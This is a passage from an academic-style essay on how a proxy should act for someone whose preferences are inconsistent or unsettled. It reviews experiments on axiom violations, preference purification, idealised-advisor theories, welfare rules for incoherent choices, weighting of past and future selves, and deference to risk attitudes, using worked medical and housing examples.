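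People may change an answer simply because someone asks about it again, so the researchers also asked about pairs that were already consistent. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised only 2% of these. They made 46% of the inconsistent pairs consistent and resolved 73% of the cycles. By the end of the second session, their violations of most axioms had fallen sharply:

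| Share of possible violations | First answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Different choices when risks unfold in one stage or two | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Different choices after turning down a safe option | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The last row is the exception. Under expected utility theory, someone choosing between two gambles should ignore a safe option she gave up earlier. Some students evidently thought it mattered, and still did after several rounds of reconsideration. A proxy who idealised their preferences by imposing all the axioms would override a view they held on reflection.

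Reflection made the students much more consistent within a session, but didn't bring them much closer to one settled set of preferences. Among those who faced the same sums of money in both sessions, first answers matched across sessions 72.5% of the time and final answers 77.7%. In 46% of the explanations for revisions, students said their first choice had been a mistake, and in 38% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues think students who gave the second explanation had come to understand their preferences better, but it is just as possible that the questions gave them new preferences.

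The students' revisions moved on average towards riskier plans. Benjamin and colleagues' statistical model suggests that most of the students favoured risk from the start and chose the safe plan by accident less often as the session went on, rather than becoming bolder. But if the model is wrong, a proxy who asks people to reconsider may also be nudging them to take more risk.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people according to their choices and asked them about the axioms directly. Each of 110 participants decided whether to let a rule such as transitivity make some choices for them. About 85% wanted the standard rules, against about 10% for rules that said the opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A". They then chose between lotteries, and those who had asked for a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When a choice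 conflicted with a rule they had asked for, they could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. A later online experiment with 500 people covered only independence and its opposite:

| Rule the person had asked for and broken | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the choice to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Transitivity | 17% | 5% | 66% |
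| Independence | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposites of the six rules | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

These figures support transitivity much better than independence. In the laboratory, people who had broken transitivity mostly changed their choices to fit it. Online, people were as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence, which suggests that many were just following whichever rule they were shown. People who did badly on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to drop it, while those who did well were about equally likely to do either. If idealising someone means making her reason better, this is weak evidence that idealising her would make her accept independence.

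Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the standard ones look attractive. They left them out and displayed the lotteries so that participants could see why someone might break a rule. One choice looked like this:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
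| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. A rule based only on the overall chances therefore favours lottery 1. But someone who takes it and gets the outcome in the last column will see that she could have had €30, and she may accept slightly worse odds to avoid that regret.

The 237 participants in the main experiment could revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule, and could change their minds about the rules. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up wanting the rule, and intentional if she kept it and ended up rejecting the rule. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. The two kinds were about equally common for the rule in the lottery example, but intentional violations clearly outnumbered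 mistakes for transitivity.

Herweg and colleagues' results differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's partly because the two teams counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had asked for a rule, so they missed anyone who had rejected it from the start. Herweg and colleagues count someone as violating a rule on purpose if she never asked for it and then leaves her choices unchanged, but she may just be tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with more conflicts to review, people left 33% of them unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

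A proxy who can still reach the principal should therefore show her the conflict and ask what she wants, without telling her which answer is rational. If her choice depends on how the options are described, the proxy should show her both descriptions. In two older experiments that Benjamin and colleagues review, some participants saw a risky programme described by lives saved, some by lives lost, and some by both. Those who saw both descriptions chose the risky option at a rate between those of the other two groups. A surgeon can give both the survival rate and the death rate, which makes the question fairer, though the patient's answer may still depend on which number she dwells on.

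### Can anyone be fully informed?

David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could be the advisor that Railton describes. To compare the lives open to a person, the advisor has to know what it is like to live each one. One of Sobel's examples is the life of an Amish person who has never known any other way of living. Someone who has already lived in a city can't find out what that life is like, because part of the experience is not knowing the alternatives.

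The advisor could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. Sobel doubted that this would produce a single verdict, because each life brings its own way of judging the others and the advisor would have to judge them all from some standpoint. An advisor who remembers both fame and a quiet religious life might find the quiet life dull or the fame empty, depending on which life's standpoint they take.

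This is a serious problem for a theory that defines a person's good by her fully informed wishes, but most proxies need to know much less. The friend can choose a flat without knowing what every possible life is like, though it would help her to know how noisy each street is at night and how late the trains run. The objection does apply to larger choices, such as whether a patient should accept a treatment that will change her personality.

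### The order of reflection

Even a limited set of facts has to reach a person in some order, and the order may affect what she ends up wanting. If the friend reflects on the flats one pair at a time, for example, her conclusion depends on which pair she starts with, even though she makes no factual mistake. The form of the facts can matter too. David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that the same fact moves people differently when presented as a photograph, a statistic or a story, and that no form is the uniquely vivid one Brandt's test would need.

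Armstrong gives order as one reason why no single method of synthesis is the right one. He also distrusts *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person's preferences and her preferences about them fully agree. He told the Future of Life Institute that it is easy to reach by having very simple preferences, or none that distinguish between outcomes. A person's preferences could also change a great deal before she reached it. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and extends his concern at every step, first to insects and then to rocks. Eventually this version of him eliminates humanity because people damage mountains.

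Each version of him in this story approves of the next, so approval at every step doesn't prevent a large overall change in his values. If each revision reduces the weight he gives to human beings by only a tenth, twenty revisions leave about 12% of it (0.9²⁰).

A proxy could act only on conclusions that the principal would reach in every reasonable order of reflection, much as Yudkowsky wanted his AI to act only where extrapolated wishes agree. Fred's diamond passes this test, but the three flats don't, so the proxy would still have to choose between them on other grounds. Armstrong would stay close to the starting point. He is content for someone to become her ideal self, but not the ideal self of her ideal self, and so on. Someone else has to judge where to stop, because the person reflecting is happy to continue at every stage.

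### Is the idealised person a stranger?

A fully informed advisor might differ so much from the actual person that the advisor's wishes no longer seem relevant. Sobel suggested that the advisor might see her actual self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that such a person would be better off dead. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information also requires a different character, since a timid or impatient person can't take in what certain lives are like. This change of character may also remove the traits that made the advisor's preferences the actual person's own, in which case it is unclear why the actual person should care what the advisor wants.

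Railton's theory has part of an answer, because the advisor says what she wants for the actual person, with that person's limits. People take advice from doctors who are nothing like them, but a doctor usually helps patients pursue aims they already have, while the ideal advisor may replace those aims. If we require the advisor to be benevolent, she must already know what is good for the principal, which the theory was meant to define. This circularity is less of a problem for a proxy, because it needs good advice more than a definition.

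Rosati later proposed a test that gives the actual person more control. An idealised wish counts only if the person, when awake, calm and thinking clearly, would accept wishes formed under those idealised conditions as a guide. Most people would accept a condition such as learning which box holds the diamond, but fewer would accept a thousand years of self-improvement.

The patient with impaired vision shows how hard the test can be to apply. She might defer to the judgment she will have in a year, because by then she will know what living with the condition is like. Or she might refuse, because she thinks she will mostly have learned to expect less. Both views are reasonable, and they can lead to opposite decisions about a risky operation. If she can't tell the proxy which view she holds, knowing how she would feel in a year doesn't settle what the proxy should do.

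## Is there a single correct utility function for the person?

The patient who has just lost some of her sight may have one utility function today and a different one in a year. Economists who favour preference purification think that some of a person's conflicting choices are mistakes, and that she has one consistent set of underlying preferences, or would have one if she reasoned well. In their view, the proxy has to find those preferences and act on them.

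The case for a single correct utility function is strongest where everyone agrees on what the mistake is. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) rejects the search for a person's true preferences as a general approach but accepts it for household energy. Several suppliers sell exactly the same product, and many customers miss the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. A proxy who moves a customer to the cheapest supplier gives her what she already wanted. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) adds the example of Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who wants wine and drinks a cup she would have refused had she known it was poisoned.

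Purifiers extend this reasoning to choices that depend on frames. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so she can't avoid influencing them. They want her to make the customers better off "as judged by themselves", and they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This standard would suit a proxy well, because the proxy could override a person's choices and still claim to defer to her.

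The plan works only if the customers' ideal choices don't also depend on the display. If perfectly attentive and informed customers would still take whatever stood at the front, the director would learn nothing from asking what they would take.

### The perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues test this with a thought experiment. Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit. He takes whichever is at the front, and each time he would pay a little extra for his choice. SuperReasoner has all of Joe's tastes and feelings, along with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.

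If a calculation could settle how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth, SuperReasoner would do it, and the display wouldn't affect him. But Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a calculation exists. If none exists, SuperReasoner can't conclude that either food is better, and he still feels drawn to the one at the front, as Joe does. He breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it, so his choices can vary with the display without any mistake on his part. The fact that Joe's choices vary therefore doesn't show that Joe has made a mistake.

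A purifier might answer that a rational person must have a complete ranking. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a preference between cake and fruit, and he could make up either. This doesn't help the director, who can't know which he would have picked. Even if she did know, it would be odd to call the result Joe's own preference.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purifiers treat a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell distorts what the agent notices and does, and the economist tries to work out what the agent would have chosen without it. Infante and colleagues argue against identifying this agent with the slow, deliberate thinking that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Deliberate thinking, they say, evolved later to help automatic thinking when it runs into difficulty, so we shouldn't expect it to produce a full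 set of consistent preferences by itself. This evolutionary argument is speculative, but the students in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment had plenty of chances to deliberate, and their final answers still differed between sessions more than a fifth of the time.

The Allais choices raise the same problem. Leonard Savage, who developed a version of expected utility theory, at first chose as most people do, taking the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. He then noticed that only eleven of the hundred tickets made a difference, and asked himself whether he would give up a sure fortune for ten chances in eleven of a larger one. He wouldn't, so he changed his second choice to the safer option and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that he had consulted his feelings about a third choice and put them ahead of his feelings about the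 second. Someone who trusted her feelings about the second choice more could decide that the first was the error.

They make a similar complaint about the 2001 corrective procedure, which removes probability weighting from a patient's answers as if she had misjudged the chances. If we told her that an outcome had a 1% chance and then asked her its chance, she would say 1%. They don't object to the procedure as regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment may likewise have to assign one home to a man with two addresses, without claiming to have discovered where he truly lives.

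### Hausman's reply and Joe at the mirror

Hausman defended a form of purification in 2016 and denied that it needed an inner agent. In his version of the story, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought these ordinary facts were enough to show that health matters more to Joe than sweets and that he would prefer the fruit if he were thinking clearly.

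Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer by telling more of Joe's story in *‘On the Econ within’*. He also believes that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too rigid about resolutions. In the cafeteria, hungry and with the cake in front of him, he weighs all this and takes the cake. Later, at the mirror with no appetite and a growing waistline, he regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit while he was in the cafeteria.

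To conclude that Joe really prefers fruit, we have to decide that he judges correctly at the mirror and wrongly at the counter. We could ask him which of the two is his true self, but his answer may depend on where he is standing. Infante and colleagues use "inner rational agent" to mean only a lasting capacity to weigh everything up correctly. Purifiers have to assume that Joe has this capacity, but they haven't said what weighing correctly consists of.

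Hausman later agreed that Thaler and Sunstein's position needs such an agent, and that economists who purify preferences of this kind are inventing a ranking where none exists. He would still put the fruit at the front, on the grounds that fruit is healthier, that health is good for people and that cake has no other important advantage. These rules of thumb needn't hold for every customer, because anyone who wants the cake can still take it. They are a sensible basis for arranging a counter, but they are much less help to a proxy who makes the final choice for one person, because the friend can't simply choose another lease if her proxy signs the wrong one.

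### Coherence without an inner agent

The philosopher Lukas Beck defends purification by changing what "rational" means. Infante and colleagues look for a mental process that would produce consistent preferences, whereas Beck counts a person as rational if her attitudes fit together, however she came by them. Philosophers call this *structural rationality*. Beck defines her purified preferences, without referring to shells or hidden capacities, as those of a version of her whose attitudes fit together and otherwise differ from her own as little as possible.

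Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes he has to choose fruit to do so, and intends to take the cake. These attitudes are inconsistent. He can make them consistent by giving up either his intention to take the cake or his intention to stay healthy. Each option changes one attitude, so neither resulting version of him is obviously closer to the actual Joe.

Beck accepts that ties like this can often occur. He treats a person's preferences as evidence about her welfare, and when they conflict, he allows other evidence to break the tie, such as the general truth that health is good for people. His account avoids the objection about the inner agent, but it relies on evidence from outside the person to break ties. Such evidence doesn't settle the choice between the three flats. Reversing any one of the friend's three preferences removes the cycle, and the proxy can't infer from any general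 truth about human welfare whether she needs space more than a short commute.

### Thoma's precision fallacy

Thoma assumes, as the purifiers do, that expected utility theory is correct, so everyone ought to have exact and consistent preferences. She also agrees that a person's preference can be mistaken by their own standards, when it fails to reflect their desires and commitments as a whole. But a requirement to settle on one consistent ranking doesn't determine which one, just as the need for all drivers in a country to keep to the same side of the road doesn't make the left the correct side.

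If a person's desires fit several consistent rankings equally well, none of these is the true measure of her welfare until she chooses one. Thoma calls this choice precisification. The *precision fallacy* is to infer that, because people ought to have precise preferences, economists can already measure their welfare precisely. Thoma describes three ways a person's desires can leave the ranking open.

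Some desires are vague. Suppose the friend wants a tasteful flat and draws no distinctions among tasteful ones. Imagine a hundred flats in a row, alike except for their fittings, which run from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful. Each flat differs from the next by only a small detail, such as one ornate door handle. One door handle can't make a tacky flat tasteful, so she is indifferent between any two neighbours. But she prefers the last flat to the first, which violates transitivity. To be consistent, she must prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere in the row, but she can't work out where from her desire for tastefulness. Some philosophers think that words like "tasteful" have sharp boundaries that nobody can detect. If they are right, there is a correct place to draw the line, but neither she nor the proxy could find it.

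A person can have exact desires and still not have settled how to trade them off against each other. Suppose flat D's building has flats of every size, and the largest is clearly better than flat C. If her preferences are complete and transitive, there must be an exact size at which a flat in that building becomes better than C. She may know that 80 square metres is enough and 40 is too little, but have no attitude that fixes a point in between. When she has to choose, she may count advantages, which is how she ended up with a cycle, or go by the pictures on the estate agent's wall, and none of these choices is a mistake on its own.

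Her attitude to risk may be unsettled too, in which case it doesn't determine which of her two Allais choices she should change. Thoma argues that expected utility theory doesn't settle the matter even once we know how strongly she wants each sum of money, because its axioms allow caution as such. Someone who wants every extra euro equally can take the safer option in both Allais choices without violating them. If people may reasonably differ in how cautious they are, a person may also be undecided about how cautious to be.

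Thoma hypothesizes that there is often no psychological fact about which way such a person should go. She doesn't test this, and doing so would be hard, because someone who misreads their settled attitudes could give the same answers as someone who has none. But purifiers need a settled fact in every case they correct, and their evidence is usually just the conflicting choices.

Thoma sets aside two kinds of inconsistency that don't come from unsettled attitudes. In the easier kind, a person has definite interests but has misjudged how to serve them, like the customer with the expensive tariff, and purification works well. In the harder kind, her desires are clear, but only inconsistent preferences would express them faithfully. Some of Benjamin and colleagues' students may be examples, since they still thought, after reconsidering, that a safe option they had given up should affect their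 later choices. A proxy for such a person has to override her desires or give up on consistency.

### What follows if her welfare is indeterminate

A proxy who commits the fallacy may try to correct choices that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose someone moves back and forth between a small flat near work and a large one near nature. The moves cost her nothing and her desires favour neither flat, so she is doing herself no harm. A proxy who calculates that the large flat is truly better for her would try to make her stay there, interfering with her for no benefit.

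Even after she settles on a ranking, her welfare may not become precise. She could refine her desires, for example by deciding exactly what counts as tasteful, or she could leave them vague and pick a ranking just to make choices. Thoma thinks leaving them vague fits better with deferring to people, because an economist who calls her desires too vague is criticising her aims. But if she has only picked a ranking, it may still be indeterminate which flat is better for her. A proxy then has a good reason to follow her ranking because she chose it.

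Thoma sees two honest approaches for economists. They can use a measure of welfare that leaves some options unranked, or they can fill the gaps with other values, such as health, provided they do so openly and under democratic control. If they fill the gaps, they are no longer measuring only what people want for themselves.

### Ranking only what she never reverses

For the first course, Thoma recommends the cautious rule that option X ranks above option Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. Bernheim and Rangel developed this rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) so that economists could judge welfare from choices without any theory of what produces them. They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner doesn't count as part of what the person gets.

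They suggest drawing this line by asking whether a description stays true when someone else makes the choice. A red car is still red if the planner picks it, so colour belongs to the option. "Chosen by her on a Monday" stops being true when the planner chooses, so the planner should treat the day as a condition.

The rule does surprisingly well with the three flats. Suppose the proxy asks the friend about each pair once and then asks her to pick from all three:

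| Flats available | Her choice |
|---|---|
| C and D | D |
| D and E | E |
| C and E | C |
| C, D and E | D |

She never chooses C when D is available, so D beats C. She never chooses E when C is available, so C beats E. She chose E over D in one case and D over E in another, so the rule doesn't rank those two. D is the only unbeaten flat, so the proxy rents it.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation never forms a cycle, however erratic the choices are. If it did, she could be offered all the options in the cycle at once. For each option, the one that beats it would also be available, so she would never choose any of them. But she has to choose something. The proof therefore depends on knowing what she would choose from the whole set as well as from pairs, and the proxy asked only about pairs. They also prove that any relation that ranks more options will sometimes rank an option she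 would choose below another available option.

Because the rule never overrules her, one stray answer can remove a ranking. If she takes D over C 999 times and C over D once, the rule leaves the two unranked. It works better when her answers vary within limits. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had to choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who already owned the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. If one person valued it both ways, the rule would rank the mug as better for her than $3 and worse than $8, but it would not rank the mug against $5.

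Bernheim and Rangel let the planner discard some choices before applying the rule, such as those the person made while confused. Discarding more choices leaves fewer conflicts, so the rule can rank more options. But discarding choices can bring back the dispute about Joe. They observe that some people trust choices made at a distance from temptation, while others think a reward can be properly appreciated only in the moment. Choices alone can't settle which view is right.

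### When several functions fit

If a person is consistent within each frame but has a different utility function in each, Bernheim and Rangel's rule usually amounts to unanimity, meaning that X beats Y if every function ranks X higher. Unanimity is one of several rules a proxy could use with more than one candidate function, and the example of the patient with impaired vision shows how these rules differ.

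Suppose perfect vision has utility 1 and blindness 0. Living with impaired vision has utility 0.80 by her values today and 0.98 by the values she would have after a year of it. An operation has a 90% chance of restoring perfect vision and a 10% chance of blinding her. A milder procedure has a 45% chance of restoring perfect vision, a 5% chance of blinding her, and a 50% chance of changing nothing. She can also decline treatment.

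| | Today's values | Next year's values | Average | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.08 |
| Milder procedure | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.895 | 0.05 |
| No treatment | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.890 | 0.10 |

The last column shows how far each option could fall short of the best one. For example, the operation is best by today's values but 0.08 worse than no treatment by next year's values.

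A proxy who acts only where the functions agree gets no answer, because they rank the three options in opposite orders. Both functions do rank this surgeon above one whose operations succeed 80% of the time, but that agreement doesn't settle whether to operate. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because no treatment is the best option under next year's values.

If the proxy *averages* the functions, the operation is the best option. This amounts to setting the utility of impaired vision at 0.89, and a proxy who used that figure every time would be safe from sure losses. But the patient doesn't hold that figure today and won't next year, and the result depends on the weights. If next year's values get more than about 56% of the weight, the best option is no treatment. Giving 1 and 0 to the same outcomes in both functions is also just a convention. If she will care twice as much about her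 eyesight next year, the proxy should double next year's utilities, which again makes no treatment the best option.

A proxy who wants to *limit the worst error* picks the milder procedure, which is never more than 0.05 short of the best option. This is appealing when the proxy can't justify particular weights and can't undo the result. But the procedure isn't best by either function, and it gives her exactly the same chances as tossing a coin between the operation and no treatment. The rule also depends on options the proxy won't take. If "no treatment" is removed from the list, the operation's largest shortfall drops to 0.04 and the milder procedure's stays at 0.05, so the proxy switches to the operation. A clinic that charged for changing a booking could collect a fee each time it withdrew or restored "no treatment".

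Finally, the proxy can *pick one function and keep to it*. The proxy then needs no weights or common scale, avoids sure losses and can explain every decision. The patient would do much the same if she made her own preferences precise by picking. But a surgeon who earns more by operating will be tempted to pick today's values, so the proxy should commit to a function, or to a public rule for choosing one, before seeing which treatment it favours.

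It makes sense to apply unanimity first, since no candidate function supports going against it. After that, the proxy should ask the patient if possible, because her decision can settle what her attitudes leave open. If nobody can ask her, averaging the functions or picking one seems better for a long series of decisions, since both keep the proxy consistent. Limiting the worst error seems better for a single decision with a fixed list of options. Whichever rule the proxy uses, the result is regularisation, so it would be wrong to tell the patient's family that the proxy had calculated what she really wanted.

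### Past, present and future selves

The patient's two utility functions conflict because her values may change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats such a person as a series of selves and takes a weighted average of their utilities. The average can include past selves as well as present and future ones.

One of his characters, Aneri, has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, and by her present values she would find it frustrating. But people tend to absorb the values of their workplace. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that conservation is worth 6 to her and wouldn't change her values, while police work is worth 3 by her present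 values and 7 by those she would acquire. If her future self has weight w, police work scores

3(1 − w) + 7w = 3 + 4w,

which is more than 6 only if w is above ¾.

It is hard to find one set of weights that suits every case. Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love it today but probably won't then, so his future values should clearly count. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest, and few people would tell her to join a band for the sake of her former self. Fernando can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once he retires he will want the money to go to his children, and neither self has an obvious claim to decide.

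A proxy can't always avoid the problem by deferring to the values the person will have when the results arrive, because those values can depend on the choice. Cheragh has a novel in mind that meets her present standards. She would regret writing it, because doing so would raise her standards, but she would also regret not writing it, because her standards would stay as they are. Deferring to future values would also let a proxy put the friend in a dismal flat on the grounds that she would get used to it. The proxy would then be acting like the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example, who asked the parent whose answer would be easier to satisfy.

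The weights may also shift over time if people give more weight to the selves closest to them. Someone whose weights shift could pay for an arrangement one year and pay to cancel it the next. Pettigrew argues that being exploitable in this way doesn't make a person irrational. A proxy who has to account for the principal's money has less excuse and should fix the weights at the start.

The choice for the patient depends on whether next year's values get more than 56% of the weight. If she will live with the result for decades but keep her present feelings for only a few months, her later values seem to deserve more weight, which favours no treatment. But she will come to hold those values only if she spends a year with impaired vision. If the operation succeeds, she never will. A proxy who refused it would therefore be turning down a 90% chance of perfect sight to respect values she need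 never have held.

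## Should the proxy adopt people's attitudes to risk?

A surgeon can know how much a patient values every outcome of an operation, agree with her about the chances, and still not know whether she would want the operation. Suppose the patient with impaired vision values her present sight at 0.85, on a scale where blindness is 0 and perfect vision is 1. An operation that restores perfect vision 90% of the time and otherwise blinds her has an expected utility of 0.90, so a proxy who maximises expected utility would accept it. But she might refuse it because she gives the possibility of blindness more weight than its 10% probability.

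Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that such a person can be perfectly rational. In her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, each person has a *risk function* r as well as probabilities and utilities. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is certain to do at least that well. We then add each step up to the next better outcome, multiplied by r of the chance of doing at least that well. With outcomes numbered from worst to best, this gives

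REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

If r leaves every chance unchanged, the formula reduces to expected utility. A cautious person's r makes chances smaller, for instance by squaring them, which is the example in Mogensen (2022), *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. If the patient squares chances, the operation is worth

0 + 0.9² × (1 − 0) = 0.81

to her. That is less than 0.85, so she refuses.

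She judges the odds correctly, and squaring describes how far she lets the chance of a good result make up for the risk of a bad one. People who square chances also make both Allais choices if €250 million has between about 33% and 83% of the utility that €1.25 billion has for them.

### Is her caution an error?

Someone who squares probabilities when valuing gambles violates independence, so an exploiter may be able to sell her a gamble and then charge her to give it up. If expected utility theory is correct, something in her preferences has to change. The corrective procedure of Bleichrodt and colleagues, which removes loss aversion and probability weighting, assumes that all her extra caution must be removed.

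Economists who favour such corrections usually defend them as *means paternalism*, which overrides a person's choice of means in order to serve that person's own ends. In *Merely Means Paternalist?*, Thoma (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that expected utility theory is correct and that prospect theory describes people accurately, but she still thinks the procedure goes further than means paternalism allows.

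Thoma's main example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally, however many he has already eaten. Offered 47 cookies for certain or an even chance of 100 or none, he takes the 47. He would take the gamble only if the sure offer fell below 45. His cousin, who values cookies in the same way, takes the gamble unless the sure offer is above 50. She thinks both are rational. Both can also satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory, as long as we give the Cookie Monster a utility function that rises more slowly as the cookies add up. His function then reflects his caution as well as how much he likes cookies.

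If a proxy made the Cookie Monster choose as his cousin does, it would respect his ends but still interfere with him for no good reason. Thoma compares this to forcing someone who prefers the left-hand road to take the right-hand one, when both lead to the same place equally well. The corrective procedure interferes in this way with everyone who is cautious, because it treats their caution as a failed attempt to be neutral about risk.

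Thoma would instead look for the consistent utility function that best fits the person's choices between gambles, which is close to what Sugden calls direct regularisation. Suppose a woman values each year of life equally but weights the years a gamble offers by the square of their probability. To her, an even chance of 40 years, with death otherwise, is as good as 10 years for certain, since ¼ × 40 = 10. If a proxy has to choose for her between that gamble and 15 years for certain, she would want the 15 years. A proxy who removes her caution gives each year the same utility, values the gamble at 20 years, and takes it. A proxy who fits a utility function to her choices gives 10 years half the utility of 40, and so takes the 15 years, as she would.

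The curve u(x) = √(x/40) fits every choice she would make between a sure number of years and a chance of 40, but it doesn't fit all her other choices. For her, an even chance of 40 years or 10 is as good as 17.5 years for certain (10 + ¼ × 30), while on the curve it is equivalent to 22.5. Given a choice between that gamble and 20 years for certain, she would take the 20 years and the proxy would gamble. Thoma's method therefore overrides her too, though less often.

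Thoma also doubts that economists can tell a person's ends from her choices. One investor may care only about money, while another also cares, for its own sake, about the probability of avoiding a loss. Both could make the same choices and be assigned the same utility function, but removing caution would take away something the second investor wants. Some studies have found that utilities estimated with prospect theory match people's direct judgements of how strongly they prefer some riskless outcomes to others. This is encouraging for the corrective procedure, but Thoma notes that the studies cover few kinds of gamble, and one used only gambles with two possible gains.

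The closest fit also has a weakness, because it keeps distortions along with genuine caution. If a patient seems more cautious when the interviewer adjusts the odds than when he adjusts the sure outcome, a proxy who fits one function to both sets of answers will treat part of that difference as her considered attitude. Bleichrodt and colleagues meant to remove only the loss aversion that comes from such framing, and would keep any intrinsic reason she has to mind losses more. Thoma replies that the two are hard to separate in practice. Still, a proxy has much more reason to respect caution that the patient shows however a gamble is described than caution she shows under only one description.

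### Choosing for one person

Suppose a patient values all her remaining years equally. One treatment will certainly shorten her life by two years. Another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it at all. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) uses this case to introduce the dispute over whose attitude to risk should guide a proxy. The second treatment shortens her life by 1.8 years on average, so someone neutral about risk would choose it. But if the patient squares the 90% chance of losing nothing, giving it a weight of 0.81, the second treatment is as bad for her as losing 18 × (1 − 0.81) = 3.42 years, and she would choose the first.

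Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that doctors should defer to a patient's attitude to risk. Most people already accept that doctors should follow a patient's own view of how good or bad each outcome is, either to respect her autonomy or because satisfying her preferences is, or usually indicates, what is good for her. Makins thinks both reasons also apply to attitudes to risk. A doctor who ignores a patient's caution won't make the choice she would have made, and she has preferences about the risks she runs as well as about outcomes.

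The main objection to adopting people's attitudes to risk is that these may be only habits of choosing. Some people decide by listing pros and cons and others go with their gut, and nobody expects a doctor to imitate them. Thoma imagines that the proxy chooses the riskier treatment for the cautious patient and she loses no years of life. The proxy deprived her of something she wanted if she valued safety for its own sake, but she got everything she cared about if caution was only her way of pursuing a longer life. On Buchak's own theory, caution is only a way of pursuing other goals, which makes it harder to justify deferring to the patient's attitude. Thoma adds that a cautious person may be happy for someone bolder to act for her.

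Makins would have doctors defer only to attitudes to risk that the patient endorses. They would not have to follow the habit of a patient who always plays it safe but wishes she could take the risks needed to get better results, or of one who habitually gambles and regrets it. Requiring endorsement also deals with the worry about mere habits, because a person can want to be cautious even if caution isn't itself a desire.

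But someone who wishes she were less cautious has rarely decided how much less. If the patient with the two treatments raises each chance to the power k, where k = 2 means squaring, she prefers the certain loss whenever k is above about 1.12. If she says only that she wants to be "a bit braver", the doctor can't tell whether she wants her k to be above or below 1.12. Her attitude may be unsettled. Makins also leaves open whether a doctor should defer to an irrational attitude, and anyone who accepts expected utility theory will consider squaring chances irrational.

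Buchak recommends that a proxy defer to the person's attitude to risk when the proxy knows it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave moderate pain in a spasm and mild pain in a pulled muscle. Buchak would apply ice unless a pulled muscle was very unlikely, so that nobody could reasonably complain that she had taken too much risk with someone else's body.

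The acquaintance could still complain that she had taken too little risk. As Thoma notes, Buchak's original argument doesn't explain why a complaint about too much risk counts and one about too little doesn't. Caution can also mean giving up a lot on average. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. An even chance of the better outcome then gets a weight of one sixth. A proxy this cautious would choose seven years of life for certain over an even chance of 40 years or none, since 40/6 is less than 7, and so give up 13 years on average. For someone in desperate circumstances, a gamble may also be the only way to reach a decent life.

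In later work, Buchak treats a person's possible futures somewhat as if they were different people competing for benefits, with priority for the worst off. In *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2017), she had argued in the other direction, from a principle about risk to the conclusion that the interests of worse-off people matter more. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) proposed a single framework for taking risks for others and for distributing benefits and burdens, whether or not the proxy knows a person's attitude to risk. The comparison between possible futures and different people supports some caution, but it is imperfect, because a patient who risks a bad future may get the good one instead, whereas a person who loses out to a stranger never gets the stranger's benefit. Thoma also asks why concern for the worst possible future should give way once we know that the patient is willing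 to risk it.

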